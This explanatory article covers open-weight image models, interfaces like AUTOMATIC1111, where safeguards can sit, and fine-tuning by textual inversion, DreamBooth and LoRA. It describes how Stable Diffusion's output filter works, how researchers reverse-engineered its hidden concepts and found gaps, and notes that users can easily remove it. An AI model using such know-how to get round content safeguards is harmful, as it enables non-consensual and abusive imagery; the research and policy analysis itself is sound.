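# Community interfaces, plugins and extensions for generative image models, and where safety controls can be applied

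## How an image model runs, and the places where a safeguard can sit

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The networks consist of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the pictures fit their descriptions. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. Since the open-weight model Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, volunteers and small companies have made much of the software around such models, including the programs where people type prompts, plug-ins for those programs, and small files that add a face, a style or a character to what a model can draw. These build on the base model, which is the image model as its developer released it, before anyone adds to it or retrains it.

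A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse a prompt or block a picture, but a person who runs downloaded weights at home decides whether to use such checks. Limiting misuse of open models therefore also requires safeguards in other places, and where they can go depends on how the parts of a model fit together.

### From prompt to picture

Most open-weight image models work by diffusion. The developer adds random noise to pictures and trains a network, the denoiser, to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time until an image remains.

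The first diffusion models ran the denoiser directly on pixels, which took a great deal of computing. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on the newer A100. They proposed latent diffusion, which first compresses pictures with an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. The denoiser works only on latents. Little is lost in the compression, because most of the bits in a digital picture record detail that people barely perceive.

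Stable Diffusion's latent has one eighth of the picture's height, one eighth of its width, and four numbers at each position, according to *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of the model card. A 512 by 512 colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432. Its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, so the denoiser processes 48 times fewer numbers each time it runs than it would if it worked on the picture directly.

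Rombach and colleagues trained versions of their model that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, with the same computing budget for each. At factors of 1 and 2, training progressed slowly because the denoiser still had to deal with fine detail. At 32, the compression destroyed too much information for the decoder to restore. Factors from 4 to 16 gave the best balance. After two million training steps, the factor-8 version scored 38 points better than the uncompressed version on FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones.

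With the networks trained, generating a picture from text takes five steps.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.
2. The program fills an array of the latent's size with random numbers. A seed, which the user can choose, fixes them, so the same seed with the same settings gives the same picture again.
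3. The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the encoded prompt and the current noise level, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
4. The sampler, a piece of ordinary code with no trained weights, subtracts a scaled part of that estimate. The result goes back to the denoiser, and the two alternate, often for a few dozen rounds.
5. The decoder turns the last latent into pixels in a single pass.

Generating a picture from text alone does not use the encoder, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out. Programs use the encoder when a user wants to rework an existing picture.

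The developer trains the denoiser to minimise ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the added noise and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of it from the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the encoded prompt τ(y). The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query Q for each position in the latent, and a key K and a value V for each piece of the encoded prompt. It outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to one. The better a position's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the output at that position, so "red" can affect one region and "sky" another. Three weight matrices produce Q, K and V, and many user-trained add-ons work by altering these matrices.

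### Guidance

Left to this procedure, a model often follows its prompt only loosely. Researchers first corrected this with a separate image classifier that pushed each step towards the right label. They had to train the classifier specially, because an ordinary one fails on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do without it. During training they deleted the label from a random share of the examples, so that a single network could make estimates both with a description and without one. When generating, the program runs the denoiser both ways at every step and combines the results:

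e = e_uncond + s(e_cond − e_uncond)

The term e_cond is the noise estimate with the prompt, e_uncond is the estimate with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and s multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w)e_cond − w·e_uncond, with s = 1 + w.)

Suppose the denoiser estimates the noise in one of a latent's 16,384 numbers as 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 0 the result is 0.20, and the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 it is 0.30, the estimate with the prompt. At s = 4 it is 0.20 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.60, which is beyond either estimate. Four is a realistic value. The sample code in *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the card for an open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs, sets the scale to 4.0 and the number of steps to 50. Each step runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without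 it, so one picture takes a hundred runs.

The exaggeration reduces variety. Rombach and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a scale of 1.5. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that could pass as part of the real collection, rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Recall, the share of the real collection's variety that the generated pictures cover, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Many programs let the user set the scale and replace the empty prompt with a list of unwanted things, called a "negative prompt". The formula then pushes the picture away from what is on the list.

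### How the parts have changed

The order of the steps has not changed since 2021, though developers have replaced almost every part. *Lens* (2026) describes a current model built largely from other people's components. Its autoencoder comes from FLUX.2, and its text encoder is GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model with 20 billion parameters. Its denoiser is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, whereas Stable Diffusion used an older design called a U-Net. Training uses flow matching, in which the network estimates a direction between noise and image instead of the noise itself. Guidance works the same way as before. Another language model rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts, and developers can replace it without retraining the rest.

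Some models also need far fewer steps. The 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein generates an image in four, according to The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*. A few open models do not use diffusion at all. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, released in November 2026, builds an image token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. Models of this kind have no denoiser, so add-ons that attach to one do not work with them. Most open-weight image models in wide use are still diffusion models, according to *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026).

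### Who runs the code

People who use a hosted service send their prompt to someone else's computers and get a finished picture back. The company that runs the service chooses the code, can read and store the prompt, can refuse it, and can change any step at any time. Users control only the settings the company offers. They may also lack lasting access to the result. On Black Forest Labs' own service, the link to a finished picture expires after ten minutes. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, call a model closed when all engagement with it passes through channels its developer controls.

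With open weights, users download the files and run the five steps on their own computer. The prompt and picture need not leave the machine, so no company has to see them. Users can also swap the sampler, retrain the denoiser or leave out a safety check. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can run and modify an open model without the developer's oversight, and that the developer cannot fully withdraw the copies if someone finds a flaw after release.

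How many people can do this depends on the hardware a model needs. The 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good gaming computer can run it. NVIDIA's new model can also be downloaded, but the company's reference set-up for a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture uses four H100 data-centre cards, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report. Smaller models can also produce high-quality images. In November 2026, Ant Group's 6-billion-parameter Ming-Image-0.2-Design led the open-weight models in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026).

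The same company can offer both hosted and open models. Black Forest Labs sells access to FLUX 3 Image through its service and publishes the weights of a sister model, the 5.6-billion-parameter FLUX 3 Image Klein. Third parties also run open weights as a service. NVIDIA does so with an earlier FLUX model, and its *FLUX.2-klein-4B* refers users to NVIDIA's own guardrails, which check before and after generation. Anyone who runs a model as a service or demo for other people is a deployer. When the deployer is a third party, it receives the prompts and decides which filters to use, and it may never have spoken to the developer.

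### Interfaces, extensions and adapters

Most people run open weights through an interface, a program such as AUTOMATIC1111's web UI or ComfyUI that loads the files, carries out the steps and presents the settings as boxes and sliders. An extension is third-party code that an interface loads to gain a function, such as reading a pose from a photograph. ComfyUI calls its extensions custom nodes, and its users can save a graph of connected steps, called a workflow, for others to load and run. An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a user adds to a base model without changing the model itself. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Because an extension is code, it can do whatever its author programmed, including things to the rest of the computer that are unrelated to images. An adapter can change only what the model draws, provided that its file format allows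 only numbers, and it needs an interface to load it and a compatible base model. Some additions need both weights and code. ControlNet, an added network that makes the image follow a pose, outline or depth map, is a set of trained weights, but the code to run it must be built into the interface or come from an extension.

### Six places for a safeguard

| Place | What a safeguard can do there | Who controls it |
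|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep harmful pictures out of the material from which the model learns | The developer of the base model; after release, anyone who trains it further on other data |
| Weights | Suppress chosen subjects through extra training | The developer until release; after that, everyone who holds a copy |
| Code that runs the model | Check prompts and pictures, mark pictures as generated | Whoever runs the code |
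| Hosted service | Filter, keep records, suspend accounts | The deployer |
| Sharing site | Refuse, label or remove models and adapters | The site's operator |
| Law | Impose duties and penalties on any of the people above, and on users | Legislatures, regulators and courts |

When a model runs on a home computer instead of a company's servers, the hosted service is no longer a place where a safeguard can sit. The other four places in the table remain, but the user now controls the code and can alter the weights.

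The FLUX.2 klein release shows how a developer can apply safeguards in several of these places. Before training, Black Forest Labs filtered pornography and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM, a term that also covers AI-generated material) out of its data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works against online abuse, helped filter the CSAM. The filtering is meant to leave the model with less to reproduce and to make it harder for users to combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture. The company then fine-tuned the model in several rounds against CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The effects of both measures are in the downloaded files, so they work on a home computer as well as on a server. However, further training can change them, and Black Forest Labs could not directly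 measure how well they hold up against fine-tuning or LoRAs.

Filters in the code are a separate layer. A prompt filter checks the request before generation starts, and an output filter checks the picture after the decoder has finished, as Stable Diffusion's own filter did. Between those two points there is only a noisy latent, and an ordinary image classifier is of little use on it because it was trained on clean images. Black Forest Labs supplies input and output filters alongside the klein weights. The licence for the 9-billion-parameter version requires users to run filters or review the results by hand, while the company only encourages deployers of the 4-billion-parameter version to do so. The code also includes an example of a pixel watermark, which the person running it can use or leave out.

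A hosted service can run the same filters where its users cannot access them. Its customers also have accounts, which people running a downloaded model do not need. On its own service, Black Forest Labs may apply several filters to one request, including some from outside firms, and it can ban users who break the rules. It attaches signed metadata to pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from, and has a reporting relationship with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

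A sharing site is a website where users publish models and adapters, such as Civitai or Hugging Face. Its operator can't see what people generate on their own computers, but controls which files they can find and download from the site. This is a large task, since Hawkins and colleagues counted over 1.2 million models on Hugging Face at the time of their study, including more than 50,000 that generate images from text. Deleting a file stops new downloads from that site but doesn't remove existing copies elsewhere.

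Law can act directly or through the people in charge of the other places where a safeguard can sit. The European Union, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a template, so this legal duty applies to the first row of the table. In its summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) reported more than a billion training pictures and described the image data as safety-filtered. A licence is a private rule that the developer writes and a court can enforce. Criminal law can also reach a person who alters a model and uses it alone at home, where no deployer or site operator can see it, but only after someone discovers what that person made.

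## The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, its removable filter and the first web interface

Before August 2022, the strongest text-to-image models ran only on their developers' servers. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service in April 2022. It said it had removed explicit images from the training data, filtered both prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later bypassed these safeguards to generate some sexual images, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of specific people on a large scale.

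Stable Diffusion was developed by the companies Stability AI and Runway and the CompVis research group at LMU Munich. Stability AI first released it to just over a thousand researchers, in a version that had no filter against pictures of public figures or toxic content, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). On 22 August, twelve days after announcing this limited release, the company published the code and weights publicly. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted the same day that most recent consumer hardware could run it.

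Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* named two safeguards: a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and an output filter enabled by default in the software package.

### The licence

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) grants everyone a free and perpetual right to use, change and redistribute the model if they follow eleven restrictions. These ban any unlawful use, exploiting or harming minors, spreading verifiably false information to hurt people, and defaming or harassing others. They also cover uses such as giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. They do not mention sexual images of adults or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), though making NCII could count as harassment or unlawful use.

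Anyone who passes the model on, or runs it as a service for others, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. This also applies to modified versions, so a volunteer who retrains the model and publishes the result must keep the restrictions. They cover the weights and anything derived from them, but not the code that runs the model. The licence does not require anyone to keep the output filter, so running Stable Diffusion without it was not in itself a breach. Some later licences do include that requirement.

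One clause of the licence reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically. The licensor has no connection to a file of weights on a home computer, so it can do neither. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable. This is a fair description of private use, since the licensor does not know who the user is, but a company that offers the model to the public is easier to find and sue.

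### How the output filter decides

The filter checks finished pictures, not prompts. Its developers did not document it, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works, based on the public code. The filter uses CLIP, the network whose text half encodes the prompts. CLIP's image half converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. The two halves give similar embeddings to a picture and its caption, so the embedding of a word such as "nudity" should be close to those of pictures that show it.

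The code contains 17 fixed embeddings, each for one unwanted concept, and each with its own threshold. With v for the picture's embedding, c_i for a concept's and t_i for that concept's threshold, the filter blocks the picture if, for any of the 17,

(v · c_i) / (‖v‖ ‖c_i‖) > t_i

The left side is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If there is even one match, the program shows a black image instead of the picture.

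Three further embeddings represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. To use invented numbers, a picture whose similarity to a concept is 0.19 passes when that concept's threshold is 0.20. If the picture also resembles a special care concept and the threshold falls to 0.18, the filter blocks it.

### What it covered

The developers published the concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and compared the results with the published embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex. The three special care concepts all describe children, so the filter was stricter about sexual content in pictures that seemed to show a child.

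The filter's list of 17 concepts did not include violence or gore, and the researchers found that the filter let such pictures through. It also allowed realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. The filter missed some explicit pictures too. A single embedding has to represent the whole picture, so when only part of the scene is explicit, the embedding can lie far from all 17 concepts.

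The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked 15 times for an ordinary swimwear picture of one well-known politician, it rejected eight of them. It rejected none when they replaced the name with another public figure's or with "a man" or "a woman". CLIP seems to have placed this politician near one of the forbidden concepts for reasons unrelated to what the pictures showed. Rando and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not measure an error rate, but other researchers had the same problem. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other classifiers to count inappropriate images automatically because the built-in filter raised too many false alarms.

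The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. The researchers thought the secrecy did more harm than good. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion could not learn from the documentation that the filter ignored violence, so it had no reason to add its own check. The developers added the filter to the code only three days before the public release.

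### A check that the user runs

A better list of concepts would have made the filter more accurate without changing who controlled it. The weights don't depend on the filter, so another program can load them without it and produce the same pictures. Kamachee and colleagues say that users who downloaded the system could trivially disable the filter.

Stability AI wrote that users could readily adjust the filter's settings, and described its purpose as removing results "that may not be desired by the model user". The design works for that purpose, because people who do not want to see explicit pictures by accident have a reason to leave the filter on. A deployer can also keep it running to control what visitors generate. But a filter on the user's own computer protects third parties only as long as the user chooses to keep it. Someone who wants to make a sexual picture of another person has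 a reason to remove it, and the person in the picture has no control over the software.

### AUTOMATIC1111's web UI

In August 2022, people ran Stable Diffusion from the command line. They had to install the programming language Python and the right versions of several libraries, then type every setting as text, so only people comfortable with such tools could use the free model at home. According to Rickard's *Automatic1111 and AI Aggregators*, most users in the first weeks ran the model's code directly or used one of its many forks, or altered copies. The forks added support for Apple computers or reduced the memory needed, and developers often copied these improvements from one fork to another.

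A programmer known only as AUTOMATIC1111 published the interface that became the most popular way around this. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, *Stable Diffusion web UI*, shows that AUTOMATIC1111 created its page on the code-hosting site GitHub on 22 August 2022, the day of the model's public release. Some accounts date the interface a month later.

The web UI starts a small web server on the user's own computer, and the user opens the page in a browser. AUTOMATIC1111 built the page with Gradio, a library that produces sliders, boxes and buttons from a few lines of Python. Rickard found the result unattractive but quick to extend, so new research techniques appeared in it almost at once. DiffusionBee, a rival desktop program, was much slower to gain features. Rickard also suggests that the makers of YouTube tutorials preferred AUTOMATIC1111's program, but does not say which cause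 mattered most.

Setting up the web UI could still take patience. *改めてAutomatic1111*, a note on the Japanese developer site Zenn, describes getting it running quickly but then having to resolve one library version conflict after another to add a single extension.

Once it ran, the page offered far more than a prompt box. It accepted negative prompts and supported inpainting, in which the user marks part of an existing picture and the model redraws only that part. Users could also switch between checkpoints, files that each hold a complete set of a model's weights, and merge two of them into a new one. The simplest merge is a weighted average of every number in the two files:

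θ_new = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

If a weight is 0.10 in model A and 0.50 in model B, and the user sets model B's share (α) to 0.3, the merged weight is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22. The calculation needs no training images and little computing power, but it works only for models of the same design. Merging let people with no training experience create and publish new models. Under the licence, each merged version of Stable Diffusion carries the original list of banned uses.

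### How an extension takes part in a generation

AUTOMATIC1111 also let other people add features without changing the main program. Each extension is a folder inside the web UI's `extensions` folder, according to AUTOMATIC1111's *Extensions*, a page of the project's documentation. AUTOMATIC1111's *Developing extensions* explains that this folder contains Python scripts and sometimes code for the browser page, which the interface adds to its own code. At fixed points, the main program calls any functions that extensions have registered there and passes them the data it is working on, so an extension can change the result as well as read it.

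The documentation lists dozens of extensions, including ones that draw poses, remove backgrounds, make animations or turn a picture into a Minecraft building plan. Two are safeguards. One, by AUTOMATIC1111, replaces sexual images with black ones, and the other, DiffusionDefender, blocks or replaces chosen words in prompts. Suppose someone has installed both, along with a third extension that rates how attractive pictures are, and then asks for a picture of a lighthouse.

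1. When the web UI starts, it loads the scripts from each folder. The extensions register their functions and add their controls to the page.
2. The user enters the prompt and presses the button. Before any image work begins, the interface passes the prompt and settings to the extensions, and DiffusionDefender can compare the words with its list.
3. The text encoder and the denoiser do their work. In each round, the interface calls extensions before the denoiser runs and again after guidance has combined the two noise estimates. None of the three needs these calls, but an extension that varies the guidance scale during generation could use them.
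4. The decoder produces the picture as an array of numbers between 0 and 1. The interface hands this array to the image censor, which would set every number to 0, making the picture black, if it judged the picture sexual. It leaves the lighthouse alone.
5. Just before the interface saves the file, the rating extension writes its score into the file's information fields.

The image censor does the same job as Stability AI's filter, at the same point in the process. Stability AI's package included a filter by default, which users could remove, whereas users of the web UI have to find and install one.

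According to its entry in the documentation, DiffusionDefender is meant for "semi-private and public instances", meaning copies of the web UI that other people can use over a network, where the owner of the computer has a reason to restrict visitors. Because extensions can run any code, including malicious code, AUTOMATIC1111 also made the web UI block the installation of new ones by default while it accepts outside connections, though the owner can override this. Both measures let the person who runs the program control its other users, but neither protects people who appear in the pictures.

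### Arguments over full user control

The programmers who wrote such interfaces let users choose their safeguards. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community for explicit AI images, defended that position in late 2022, after Stability AI had removed nude pictures from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2. "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything", the moderator said in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, arguing that new tools should not be blocked either. Rando and colleagues' findings about the first filter lend this position some support. The filter blocked lawful pictures and used a list that users could not read. The researchers warned that developers could use such hidden lists for censorship.

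The comparison with a brush leaves out skill, however. Painting a convincing likeness takes years of practice, and before 2022 making a convincing fake photograph took time and experience with an editing program. Kamachee and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion alone did not remove this obstacle, and that early users who made NCII mostly targeted celebrities. In their account, tools that volunteers built in the following months changed this. New training methods let users teach the model a person's face from a handful of photographs, inpainting let them start from an ordinary picture, and friendly interfaces let people without technical knowledge do both. Private individuals then became targets as well.

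The order of events is consistent with this account, but the figures are weak evidence about the effect of any one interface. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those totals include grooming guides and "nudify" apps as well as generated images, and depend on how many cases people notice and report. Kamachee and colleagues also cite 34 providers of synthetic NCII whose websites drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. Customers of such sites don't need to run an interface themselves.

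Much of the disagreement is about how much a small obstacle reduces harm. A filter on by default in the web UI would not have stopped anyone who could edit the code or find an edited copy. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles still reduce harm because some people give up when misuse takes effort. Nobody tested this for the web UI, for example by releasing it with and without a default filter.

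### GitHub as an overseer

AUTOMATIC1111 distributed the program through GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so GitHub could interfere with its distribution. GitHub had dealt with similar software before. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), it appears to have limited downloads of a face-swapping program to people with accounts in 2018 and lifted the restriction in 2019. In 2019 someone posted DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women, and its creator removed the code after an outcry.

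According to PopTopic's *Stable Diffusion*, GitHub suspended AUTOMATIC1111's account on 5 January 2023 and took the web UI offline, then soon restored both. PopTopic is a weak source, and its article wrongly describes Stable Diffusion as a method of compressing data. However, the Zenn note also mentions the ban and describes installing the web UI from a copy on another host, GitGud. The note is dated 14 January 2022, before Stable Diffusion existed, which must be a slip for 2023. The suspension therefore very probably happened, but the reason is unknown. PopTopic reported only rumours, including mass complaints by opponents of AI art, and said that GitHub had given no official explanation, so the episode is not evidence that GitHub was enforcing a safety rule. It does show that a code host could suddenly cut off the main source of the program, and that users could turn to another host.

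GitHub adopted an explicit rule on synthetic and manipulated media tools in 2024. During the public comment period, one user asked whether it would ban Stable Diffusion, AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and the later interface ComfyUI, since people often used them to make deepfakes. A staff member replied on the proposal's discussion page, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, that general-purpose tools could stay and that the ban would apply to tools made specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation. The user objected that this would leave the most common tools untouched, but the staff member expected the rule to reduce the supply of ready-made tools for a mass audience.

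GitHub's policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, covers projects that are designed for making NCII or CSAM, or that encourage or even suggest making it. Moderators consider how a project is set up and advertised, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. Under the rule on links, GitHub asked the developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, to remove links to a site that promoted NCII, but said that it wanted the code to stay public. The developer complained that the links led only to the site's forum, and warned that such rules would drive deepfake research underground. The policy permits AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, but a project with nearly the same abilities could be treated differently because of how its authors present it.

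### The project in 2026

The web UI was still on GitHub in April 2026, when AUTOMATIC1111's profile listed it with 162,000 stars and 30,300 forks. Users give stars to projects they like, and these accumulate over the years, so they do not measure current use. The last code change that Ecosyste.ms recorded was on 3 May 2025, two days before it last checked the project.

Some development had moved to other programs by then. In early 2024 Lvmin Zhang, the creator of ControlNet, started a fork called Forge, which generated pictures faster on graphics cards with little memory. Zhang originally planned to contribute the improvements to the main project. That August, Forge added support for Black Forest Labs' FLUX models, which AUTOMATIC1111's version could not yet run.

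## Fine-tuning by users: small files that teach a model a new subject

A base model can draw a dog, but not a particular family's dog, because it has never trained on pictures of that animal and no written description is exact enough. Users can teach it a new subject by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new pictures. In 2022 and 2023, they took up three ways of doing this: textual inversion, which trains a single new word; DreamBooth, which retrains the model's own weights; and LoRA, which trains a small file that holds a change to those weights.

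### Textual inversion

The text encoder starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each word or part of a word in the prompt. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, August 2022) showed that a vector that belongs to no existing word can stand for a new subject. The user makes up a placeholder word, written S*, and supplies three to five pictures of the subject. Training then searches for the vector that minimises the denoiser's original training objective on these pictures, with prompts such as "A photo of S*". It changes only this vector and none of the model's weights. The user can then write S* in any prompt, for example "an oil painting of S*".

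Gal and colleagues tested this on an earlier latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters. Learning one subject took about two hours on two data-centre graphics processors. The results resembled the training pictures about as closely as those pictures resembled each other, according to a measure based on CLIP. The researchers advised caution about this score because CLIP is less sensitive to exact shapes than to what a picture shows. As the vector moved further from those of ordinary words, the pictures looked more like the subject but followed the rest of the prompt less closely. This trade-off appeared both in the automatic scores and in 1,200 questionnaire responses. Descriptions written by people did poorly both at capturing the subject and at following the rest of the prompt.

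Because the model doesn't change, the new word can only make it draw what it could already draw. The method often captured a subject's general character but missed its precise shape, and it failed to place two learned subjects side by side. Gal and colleagues wrote that the method did not preserve identity well enough for forged pictures of private individuals to be a concern. They worried more that people would train on an artist's work without consent.

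### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month by researchers at Google and Boston University, removes this limit by training the denoiser as well. The researchers captioned each of three to five pictures "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" ties the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs. The same kind of link let the model show a cat from behind after training on four pictures of its front. In a test on five subjects, likeness scored 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When the noun for a backpack was "can", some backpacks came out cylindrical.

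Training a whole model on so few pictures damages it. It gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs, and it tends to repeat the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues therefore had the original model generate pictures of "a dog" first, and then trained on those alongside the user's own. For a denoiser that estimates noise, and without the weighting of noise levels, the objective becomes

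‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ("a [V] dog"))‖² + λ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t, t, τ("a dog"))‖²

The first term, the denoiser's ordinary objective, teaches the new subject. The second, called the prior-preservation loss, penalises changes in what the model generates for dogs in general, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In a test on 15 subjects, adding the second term reduced the resemblance between other members of the class and the trained subject from 0.664 to 0.493. Variety rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.391, but images of the subject itself lost some likeness, falling slightly from 0.712 to 0.684.

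The main experiment used 30 subjects, including 21 objects and nine animals such as dogs and cats. It produced four pictures for each of 25 prompts per subject, or 3,000 in total. Ruiz and colleagues then ran DreamBooth and textual inversion on Stable Diffusion and asked 72 people to compare the results, which gave 1,800 answers on likeness. DreamBooth won by 68% to 22% on likeness and by 81% to 12% on following the prompt, with the rest undecided. The developers were testing their own method against a rival, though the gap is large. The scores are weak evidence about human faces because the subjects were all objects or animals.

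The team developed DreamBooth for Imagen, which Google did not release, but other programmers soon published free versions of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion. Training took about five minutes on an A100, a data-centre card, but needed more graphics memory than most hobbyists had. It also produced a complete new model each time, so a user with ten subjects had to store ten models. The cloud company Replicate put the size of each at several gigabytes in *Introducing LoRA*.

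### LoRA: storing only the change

Microsoft researchers had already dealt with a larger version of this storage problem, since each fine-tuned copy of the language model GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) proposed keeping the original weights fixed and storing only a compressed form of the change.

Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces it with W + ΔW, where ΔW is as large as W itself and holds d × k numbers. LoRA requires ΔW to be the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

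W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The person training the adapter chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and dividing it by r reduces the need to adjust other settings when the rank changes. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins with exactly the base model. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 8, B holds 1,280 × 8 = 10,240 numbers and A holds 8 × 1,280 = 10,240, for a total of 20,480 trained numbers, or 1.25% of the full matrix. For a d by d matrix and rank r, the share is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles the file size. An adapter that changed a hundred 1,280 by 1,280 matrices at rank 8 would hold about two million numbers, or about 4 megabytes at two bytes each.

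The saving makes the adapter less flexible. Suppose that r = 1, B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (2, 0, 1). Their product is a 3 by 3 matrix with the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3). Every row is a multiple of A, whatever B is. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a simplified picture of what such a product does inside an image model. A responds to a cue in the layer's input, such as the word for the new subject, and B adds a fixed direction to the output whenever the cue is present. An adapter of rank 8 has eight such pairs per matrix.

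Hu and colleagues found that LoRA came close to or beat full retraining in two tests on GPT-3. When they fine-tuned the model to turn questions into database queries, it was correct 73.8% of the time with all 175 billion parameters retrained, 73.4% with LoRA and 4.7 million trained parameters, and 74.0% with LoRA and 37.7 million. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller LoRA scored 91.7%, against 89.5% for full retraining. When they adapted two matrices in each attention layer, a rank of 1 scored within a fraction of a point of a rank of 64. They did not expect a low rank to work this well for every task. Retraining all the weights could well work better for teaching a model a language it had not trained on, for example.

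The programmer Simo Ryu, known online as cloneofsimo, adapted LoRA to Stable Diffusion in late 2022. Ryu's GitHub project page advertised files of 1 to 6 megabytes and training twice as fast as DreamBooth's. Hugging Face had released its own training scripts by February 2023, according to *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (He, 2023). Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* gave an example file of 3 megabytes and listed gaming cards such as the RTX 2080 Ti as sufficient for training. DreamBooth remained useful because the two methods can be combined, with LoRA storing what the model learns from DreamBooth's captions and class pictures.

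### Sliders and stacks

Because a LoRA is something added to the base model, an interface can multiply it by any number s before adding it:

W′ = W + s(α/r)BA

With the slider s at 0, the user has the base model. At 1 the adapter has its full effect, and at 0.5 it makes half the change to each weight. If a weight is 0.30 and the adapter raises it by 0.08 at full effect, setting s to 0.5 gives 0.34. The picture doesn't necessarily change by half, because the results computed with these weights pass through many more layers. Many adapters come with a trigger word, which the user puts in the prompt to call up the new subject.

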